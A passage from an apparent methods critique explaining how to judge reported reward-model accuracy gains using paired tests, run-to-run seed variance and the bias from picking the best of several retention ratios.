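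By this standard, two of the gains over random selection that Qi and colleagues report for reward models are clear, 4.0 points on Skywork and 3.1 on UltraFeedback. The other two, 1.7 on SHP and 1.3 on RLHFlow, are not. The 22-point loss in reasoning on Skywork is far larger than the noise.

A paired test is sharper because both models answer the same prompts. Prompts that both rank correctly, or both get wrong, say nothing about which model is better. Only the disagreements count. If b is the number of prompts that only the first model gets right, and c the number that only the second gets right, then

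difference in accuracy = (b − c) / n

standard error of the difference = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

Suppose two reward models disagree on 300 of the 2,985 prompts, and the first is right on 180 of those and the second on 120. The first model's accuracy is then 2.0 points higher. A paired test gives this difference a standard error of 0.6 points, so it is more than three standard errors from zero. Treating the two scores as independent would give a standard error of 1.1 points, and the same result would look inconclusive. Pairing has no advantage if the models' errors are unrelated, because at 75% accuracy they would disagree on 37.5% of the prompts and both formulas would give the same standard error. But reward models that start from the same base model and train on overlapping data usually make many of the same mistakes.

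A paired test needs the result for every prompt, but most papers report only totals. Releasing a file with one line per prompt would let readers run the test themselves.

Even a paired test only compares two particular trained models. The results can change with another seed, which changes the order of the pairs and the starting weights of the scoring layer, or with another random control, which contains different pairs. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the difference between two methods with one run each has a standard error of 1.1 points from this source alone, and adding test prompts doesn't reduce it. With five runs per method, it falls to 0.5 points.

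Testing many retention ratios can also produce false gains. If six ratios were equally good and each score had an independent error of 0.8 points, the best score would still be about 1.0 point above the average. In the SHP experiment, the score at 15% is only 0.7 points above the average of the six scores from 10% upwards. The models share test prompts, so they also share some of the error, but a peak of this size is still weak evidence for an optimum. Choosing the ratio on the validation set and running the test set once, at that ratio, avoids the problem.
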